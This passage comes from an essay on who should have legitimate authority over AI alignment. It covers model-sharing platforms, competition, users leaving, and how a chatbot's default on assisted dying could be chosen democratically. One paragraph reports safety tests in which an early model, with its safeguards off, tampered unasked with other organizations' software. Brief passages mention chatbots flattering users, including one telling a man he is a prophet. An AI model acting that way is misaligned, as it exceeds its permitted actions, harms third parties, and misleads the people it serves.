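Outside developers also depend on model-sharing platforms. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, who have shared at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. In September 2026 Nvidia, whose chips run most leading AI systems, agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion, with roughly $11.9 billion going to investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia. The people who uploaded the models had no vote on the sale as users, although their work accounts for much of the platform's value.

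Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has pledged to keep Hugging Face open to models and computing services from the whole industry, and not to require users to have Nvidia chips. He may well keep his word, since Nvidia would gain little by driving developers away. But users can only remind him of the pledge or complain if he breaks it, as was the case for ChatGPT's subscribers with Altman's promise of notice.

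The US government has more options. In late October the Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department can ask a court to block a merger, or it can settle for conditions that a court will enforce, which could make Huang's pledge binding. It may also do nothing, since it routinely questions companies about mergers and doesn't always sue.

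Here an accountable body can demand information from a company and try to stop its actions without its consent, a power people don't get by downloading a model. But the department's concern is competition, so it could make sure that Hugging Face treats every chipmaker equally without taking a position on whether the company should host a tool for making fake nude pictures.

### Inspecting, competing and leaving

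Defenders of open models can fairly reply that letting outsiders inspect them is very valuable, even if nobody has to act on the results. Outsiders have made useful discoveries with much less access. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's own recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. With open weights, researchers wouldn't have to rely on volunteers' reports to see how a model behaves.

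Inspection clearly adds to public knowledge. But YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response to Mozilla's work, so Mozilla couldn't tell what it had achieved. The FairFare project got further by collecting pay records from drivers for ride-hailing apps. The drivers used the results to organize, and the findings influenced legislation. The drivers gained power from this knowledge because they took it to a body that could make rules for the companies. Inspection is also limited to what a company publishes. Researchers who study Muse Glimmer for a year will learn little about the models Meta keeps closed.

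Competition is a better argument that access gives people power over developers, because it can push developers to change without a vote or a law. If a model refuses to answer ordinary questions about sexual health, somebody can publish an altered copy that answers them, and the developer may relax its rules to keep its users. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, probably in part because they could cancel. Meta returned to open releases when Chinese companies dominated the field, and that competition may have influenced it more than any public body did.

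Competition pushes developers towards what their users want, which can be bad for everybody else. A company that prevents its image generator from making fake nudes may lose some users to an altered copy without the safeguard, and the people in the pictures aren't customers of either. Competition therefore gives users some power but leaves everyone else without a say. Its effects also last only while there are rivals, which is why the Justice Department's questions about Hugging Face matter. Most people already accept that other goods need public oversight even when sellers compete, as with food inspections of bakeries.

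The remaining reply is that users can leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", leaving an organization that gets worse, and "voice", staying and trying to change it. Users can exit quickly and without anyone's permission, and they put pressure on a company when they do, since every cancelled subscription costs it money.

The option to leave works best when people can take what they value with them. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails can switch in an afternoon. Many of GPT-4o's admirers couldn't, because they thought of the model as a particular companion who existed nowhere else. One said publicly of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". In Wu's collection, only 2.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT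 users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of the model before it was retired. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to programmers, but four days after the retirement it withdrew the version for programmers that matched the recent ChatGPT model. According to Wu, the newest fixed version left was from November 2024, so anyone who relied on it got an older model than the one they had used in ChatGPT.

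Leaving also differs from having a say. A person who moves out of a badly run town escapes its council but doesn't change how it treats her former neighbours. She may even make things worse for them because, as Hirschman pointed out, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have complained the loudest if they had stayed.

Being able to leave gives users a little power over the developer, but only while there is a better alternative. Users still don't learn why the system changed, and people who are affected by the system but don't use it gain no power at all. A loan applicant can't switch to another algorithm if every bank in town has bought the same one. If a man who thinks he is a prophet keeps using ChatGPT, his wife can't quit on his behalf.

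## Which sense bears on whether AI is legitimately aligned

A chatbot that tells a man he is a prophet is probably breaking its developer's rules. The problem is harder to identify when a chatbot follows its rules perfectly but the people who live with its answers had no part in choosing those rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divides alignment into the technical problem of making an AI system reliably follow certain values and the normative problem of deciding what those values should be. The normative problem also raises the question of who has the right to choose those values.

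### Following the rules and choosing them

Assisted dying is a useful example because thoughtful people disagree about it and more facts are unlikely to settle it. A health professional prescribes or administers lethal drugs at a patient's voluntary request, subject to safeguards. Twycross (2024), in *Assisted dying*, says a good law must balance compassion and the patient's autonomy against respect for human life and the autonomy of doctors.

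Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong, without asking for a particular slant. The answer is the chatbot's default. The company could have the chatbot set out both sides, defend the patient's right to choose, advise against assisted dying, or decline to discuss it. None of these is fully neutral. Even a balanced answer treats both sides as reasonable and has to use some name for the practice. *Assisted death in eating disorders* notes that people often choose terms for it to shape the debate, and American terms range from "physician assisted suicide" to "death with dignity".

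Suppose the company's staff decide that the chatbot should advise against assisted dying. After training, it does so in 995 of 1,000 test conversations, so it is closely aligned with its rules. But a few employees made the choice, and a dying woman in Oregon, where voters approved assisted dying in 1994, now gets advice based on their opinion. Conversely, an elected parliament might set a rule that a chatbot fails to follow in a third of conversations. More training would fix the second problem but not the first, because it would only make the company's chatbot follow the employees' opinion more closely.

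Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that the leading alignment methods lack political legitimacy when a model's answers are morally controversial. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, and Anthropic's use of a written constitution. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, by Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, replies that these are techniques for getting values into a model, not for choosing them. Either philosophers or the public could write a constitution, and Anthropic's experiment showed that the same training works with a public one.

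Steingrüber and Baum are right about the distinction, but the people who apply the technique also make some of the choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that the annotators who compare answers have a lot of unexamined freedom to decide which one is better. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of comparisons, the written principles conflict or don't favour either answer. For example, "respect the patient's choices" and "protect vulnerable people" are both sensible principles, but they conflict when a terminally ill patient is also depressed, and an annotator then has to decide which matters more.

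A public body that wrote the principles would therefore also have to check the model's answers. Razeghi adds that it should check answers given in real use, because a fixed set of old test answers can miss failures. This checking is difficult, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that it is hard to see how a constitution shapes a model's behaviour at all.

A company that has its model do whatever the user wants may still have to choose values. Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow, and the woman in Oregon would get quite different help depending on which one the system followed.

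| What the AI follows | Meaning | What happens if she asks whether to request assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | It answers yes or no, if she asked for one word |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | It helps her think the decision through |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | It leans in favour, because she has mostly read articles in favour |
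| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It tells her about pain relief she hasn't heard of |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It needs a view on whether a longer life would be better for her |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | It needs someone's moral view of assisted dying |

Gabriel borrows a warning from the economist Amartya Sen that people who have had little get used to expecting little. A woman who has never had decent care might ask to die because she assumes nothing better is available, so the upper rows, which leave the decision to her, may be less safe than they look. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that leave people free to direct an AI system within moral limits, though somebody has to choose those limits.

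### One default under four kinds of democratization

Under wider use, each user can steer the model away from its default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the model follows instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users. An earlier version of the spec placed "Assume an objective point of view" at the user level, according to a list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, so a user could ask for something else. Two students on opposite sides of a debate about assisted dying could each get the strongest case for their own side.

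OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to give users a lot of freedom. But OpenAI still sets the limits and the default, which many people will never change. Mowshowitz's list also includes a rule against encouraging self-harm. OpenAI has to decide whether that rule covers helping a terminally ill patient apply for a lawful assisted death, and neither the patient nor her state legislature takes part in the decision.

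Letting users steer a model too easily is also risky. A model that picks up a user's opinion and agrees with it would tell a devout nurse that assisted dying is wrong and a campaigner that it is a right. Both would get an answer they like without learning why others disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that on such questions a model should keep the disagreement visible and change its answer only for reasons the user can see.

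Under open development, other people can build models with other defaults. A Catholic hospital group and a right-to-die society could each adapt Muse Glimmer to its own view. Having these alternatives affects the legitimacy of a default. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that the refusal doesn't coerce its owner if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, any more than a vegan supermarket does. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, the people who wrote its rules are coercing her through it. By the same reasoning, a company needs much less public authority to set a default on assisted dying when users can easily find a different one.

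Open development can reduce a default's power over people if they have real alternatives, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to set the default. Ten models that all advise against assisted dying would offer no more choice than one, and a patient can't switch chatbots if the hospital has bought only one. People who never use the chatbot, such as the patient's children, don't get a choice either.

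Profit-sharing has the least bearing of the four on whether a chatbot's default is legitimate, because a company can pay people without consulting them. If OpenAI paid every adult $1,000 a year, a disability campaigner who thinks the default puts people like her at risk would still have just as strong an objection. The money could matter indirectly, since people with some financial security may find it easier to campaign against the default.

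Democratic governance is the only one of the four that gives people outside the company authority over the default. A regulator could require companies to publish their rules on contested moral questions, have a panel chosen by lot review them, and order changes that a court could enforce. The regulator might require only that a chatbot describe the local law accurately, mention palliative care, and not press anyone towards a decision, and let the company settle the rest. People who disliked the requirements could campaign to change them.

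### Whether governance takes precedence

If a parliament banned chatbots from recommending assisted dying, the right-to-die society could no longer distribute its model, and users could no longer ask for that advice. Seger and colleagues think that governance should prevail over wider use and development in such cases. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Wider use, wider development and shared profits aren't good in themselves, because each can do harm.
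2. Whether they are desirable depends on the people they affect.
3. Democratic processes are the right way to bring those people's differing views into a decision.
4. So if a democratic process favours restricting access, the restriction should prevail.

They point to nuclear weapons and hazardous laboratories. Laws and treaties restrict access to both, and few people would call that undemocratic.

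The second step is unclear because Seger and colleagues sometimes say that the value of access depends on the "acceptance and desire" of the people affected, and sometimes on their "interests and values". These can differ, since a vaccine can be in the interests of someone who doesn't want it. If the value depends on interests, experts might sometimes judge those better than voters, and the third step needs another argument. A majority's desires could override a minority's freedom if the value depends on desires instead.

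Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about majorities for this reason. He distinguishes "pluralist" democracy, in which people with very different beliefs share control over how the state governs them, from "homogenizing" democracy, in which the majority's values shape everything. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every building. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque but would probably lose the vote. Seger and colleagues' argument seems to imply that the mosque would be undesirable because most of the people affected don't want it.

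Seger and colleagues count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes, so they can reply that a democracy with freedom of religion would let the Muslims build. But if the town repealed that protection by a fair vote, it would still wrong the Muslims by stopping them. Their freedom to worship therefore can't get its value from the majority's approval. The same is true of the Oregon woman's freedom to read arguments for a choice that her neighbours think is sinful.

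The argument that governance should take precedence is much stronger when access endangers other people. Masley largely agrees. He thinks the public should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and can demand unusual interventions if AI makes very powerful weapons easy to obtain. He disagrees mostly about ordinary uses, where he fears that critics will exaggerate the harm to others so they can control behaviour they dislike. On balance, governance should take precedence where one person's access puts others at serious risk, but a majority shouldn't be able to forbid a conversation merely because it disapproves.

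Masley also opposes making models represent majority opinion. He cites polling in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and he is glad that the leading chatbots don't agree. He would prefer different communities to have powerful models of their own, though he is "not eager for CreationistGPT". This is a good objection to a chatbot that repeats whatever most people think, but not to a public body that sets rules for chatbots, which could require accurate history and a balanced answer on assisted dying. Masley acknowledges that current models reflect many of his own values, so he has less reason than most people to mind who chose those values.

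OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra are a different kind of test, because the company restricted access without a public decision. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

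There were good reasons for caution. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model tampered, without being asked, with software that other organizations relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

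Most people would probably have voted for OpenAI's limits, but no vote was held. Calling the limits democratic takes the public's approval for granted, as Seger and colleagues say advocates of wide access do. The limits also have drawbacks. A security worker at a small hospital may want Astra's help to test her own network, and OpenAI decides whether she gets it. OpenAI also decides when to relax the limits, which it has said it plans to do.

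OpenAI was right not to wait for a vote, since it can lift a restriction later but couldn't undo the damage from a serious attack. That justifies a temporary restriction more than a permanent private power to decide who gets the tools. Seger and colleagues cite BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, as an example of how one company can harm everyone else. OpenAI's decision was much more careful, but if competition had pushed it to release everything, the hospital would have had no more say than it has now. A public body should at least be able to review the restrictions and decide when they end.

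### Gabriel's fair principles

A public body also needs a way to choose principles that the losing side can accept. Gabriel argues that it should look for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found that theory, reasonable people would still disagree, and an AI system built on it would impose one group's values on everyone else. He suggests three ways to find such principles.

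One approach is to look for an "overlapping consensus", the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on shared principles that people support for different reasons. For example, a Muslim, a Marxist and a utilitarian might all oppose torture. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for a global consensus. But he warns that rights against harm have wide support but limited scope, and that rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support.

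Human rights would rule out a chatbot that pressured disabled people to die. They wouldn't settle whether a chatbot's default should be balanced or supportive, because one side of the assisted dying debate appeals to the right to life and the other to the right to run one's own life. Codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but a lot of disagreement about what they meant. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could both sign a code that promised to respect "dignity".

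Gabriel's second route is Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a patient in pain, a disabled person whose relatives find her a burden, or a doctor with religious objections. Not knowing which, they would probably want a chatbot to give accurate information without pushing a view. This supports the balanced default fairly well, but people who run the thought experiment can easily reach the conclusions they already held.

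The remaining route is to combine people's actual views, by voting or some other method. Gabriel thinks a democratic vote can add something that the other routes lack, because it shows that people have endorsed the principles as well as that the principles are justified. But voting has a well-known flaw, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups:

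| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants open discussion | Balanced answer | Supportive answer | No answer |
| Thinks the right to choose is obvious, and balance flatters its opponents | Supportive answer | No answer | Balanced answer |
| Thinks chatbots should stay out of it | No answer | Balanced answer | Supportive answer |

Two-thirds of voters prefer a balanced answer to a supportive one, two-thirds prefer a supportive answer to none, and two-thirds prefer no answer to a balanced one. Whichever option wins, most voters would prefer another. If the organizers hold a vote between two of the options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A company that controlled the order of the votes could therefore get any of the three results, even if the votes were counted honestly.

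Experts might try to avoid a vote by using a rule for moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which gives each moral view $i$ a probability $p_i$ and scores each default $d$ by how good it is on that view, $C_i(d)$:

$$EC(d) = \sum_i p_i\, C_i(d)$$

Suppose the experts assign a 60% probability to the view that autonomy comes first and 40% to the view that protecting life does. A balanced answer that scores 6 out of 10 on both views has a total of 6. A supportive answer that scores 9 on the first view and 0 on the second has a total of 5.4, so the balanced answer wins. If the experts raise the 60% to 70%, the supportive answer's total rises to 6.3 and it wins instead. The rule helps show what the answer depends on, but somebody has to choose the probabilities. Gabriel similarly argues that people who use such methods still have to persuade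 others who would assign different probabilities.

Gabriel and Keeling's later paper, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), puts more weight on the process. They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions or to be "helpful, honest and harmless", because its developers also owe a justification to the other people it affects. They think principles from a fair process can provide that justification. The argument applies well to assisted dying, since a chatbot could be very helpful to a man who wants to persuade his elderly mother to choose it.

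### Abiri's case for regulating legitimacy

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that regulators should aim for legitimacy as well as safety, because even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a legitimacy crisis. His main evidence is social media, which made it far easier to speak and organize, but people still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech.

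Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, so he is writing about whether people accept power, not whether it is morally justified. He cites research in China which found that legal formalities, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies seem more legitimate, including online censorship. A government could publish clear, stable rules that stop chatbots from criticizing it, and some of its citizens would think better of the censorship, but that wouldn't give the government the right to censor them.

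He recommends three things. "Integration" means making AI rules in institutions that a community already regards as speaking for it. "Familiarity" means publishing the rules and the reasons for them in forms that the community can understand and use. "Contestation" means giving people a real chance to challenge a decision before someone impartial, with a remedy if they succeed. For assisted dying, Oregon's legislature might authorize a regulator to approve a default. The regulator would publish the default and its reasons in plain English, and the woman or her family could appeal if the chatbot broke it.

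These proposals are also good under the moral definition of legitimacy, because they give people authority over the rules and a way to enforce them. Integration matters most. Abiri thinks Meta's Oversight Board can make the company's moderation fairer but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A company could similarly offer excellent appeals against its chatbot's answers while keeping sole control of the rules. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an institution publishes rules and holds consultations that change nothing.

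### Which public decides

People use ChatGPT both in the Netherlands, where assisted dying has been legal since 2002, and in countries where it is a serious crime. A single global vote on how ChatGPT handles the subject by default would respect everyone equally, but the Dutch, who are about 0.2% of the world's population, would have little effect on the result. A world assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot would include about two Dutch people.

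Each country could instead set the default for its own residents. This suits assisted dying, because the law differs by country and a company can adjust its chatbot's answers to match. But Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't in itself give a government the right to decide how AI is used there, especially if the government is oppressive. A dictatorship's rule on assisted dying, for example, would have the force of law without its people's consent. Seger and colleagues also note that existing democratic institutions can settle only matters that stay within the borders of democratic societies.

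Local control also fails when the effects cross borders. Someone in Ohio could use Astra's cyber functions to attack a hospital in Manila, so American approval wouldn't be enough to authorize releasing them. Because the weights are open, a country that banned the right-to-die society's model couldn't stop its residents from downloading a copy from abroad.

Abiri proposes that a national or city institution write general rules and that other places add their own. He doubts that people in many different countries would recognize a single global set of rules. His proposal is probably the best available answer for chatbots, although the country that writes the general rules, which at present would often be the United States, has more influence than the rest. For dangers that cross borders, governments would need something closer to a treaty.

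Companies may also dislike the views of the public they consult. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on an outside ethics board that Google set up and abandoned within about a week, after protests over a conservative member. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that sharing power with the world's public would give influence to people whose views Google's staff would find more offensive than that member's. Masley responds that he has no interest in the Taliban's opinion of how chatbots should behave. It is fair to dismiss the Taliban, an unelected government, but Afghan women are also part of the public, and a process that consulted only governments would leave them out.

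### Fair procedures and bad values

Even the right public can make a bad decision. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) states a common view in political theory that democratic decisions are legitimate because of the procedure that produced them, "whether correct or incorrect". Otherwise voters would have authority only when they were right, and people would again have to argue about who was right.

Deferring to a fair assembly works for ordinary mistakes. If the assembly chooses a balanced default when a supportive one would have been better, the company should use the balanced one, and critics should try to change the assembly's mind. Deference is much harder to accept if the assembly decides that chatbots should tell disabled people that an assisted death would be considerate to their families. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that alignment can reflect majority values while placing serious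 burdens on minorities, and this decision would place an extreme burden on disabled people.

One solution is to guarantee some rights that a vote can't override. In a later essay, Gabriel argues that AI systems that form part of society's basic institutions must support citizens' rights, with particular attention to the worst-off. But someone has to choose those rights, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that the democratic procedure has the same problem, because "one person, one vote" is already a moral principle and justifying it by a vote would be circular.

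The circle is less serious for some rights than for others. A fair vote has authority because it treats people as equals. A rule telling disabled people that their lives are a burden denies that equality, so the assembly can't defend the rule by appealing to the fairness of its vote. This argument doesn't depend on a complete theory of rights, and it still leaves most of the dispute over assisted dying to ordinary politics, because both a balanced default and a supportive one can treat everyone as equals.

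Steingrüber and Baum also raise the opposite worry, that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Everyone might accept that a chatbot shouldn't lie about the law, but that doesn't determine what it should say to the woman in Oregon. Any fuller rule will go against somebody's values, so people have to be able to accept the process even when the decision goes against them.

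Whole societies can also be wrong for a long time. In 1960, when sex between men was still a crime in England, a fair English assembly might well have told a chatbot to describe homosexuality as an illness. For this reason, Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. A chatbot makes the danger worse because its default answers reach the people who will vote on the next defaults. If it had told millions of people for ten years that homosexuality was an illness, the next assembly would have been less likely to notice the mistake. This is a reason to choose defaults that explain the disagreement, even where a majority would prefer a verdict, and to set a fixed date for reviewing them.
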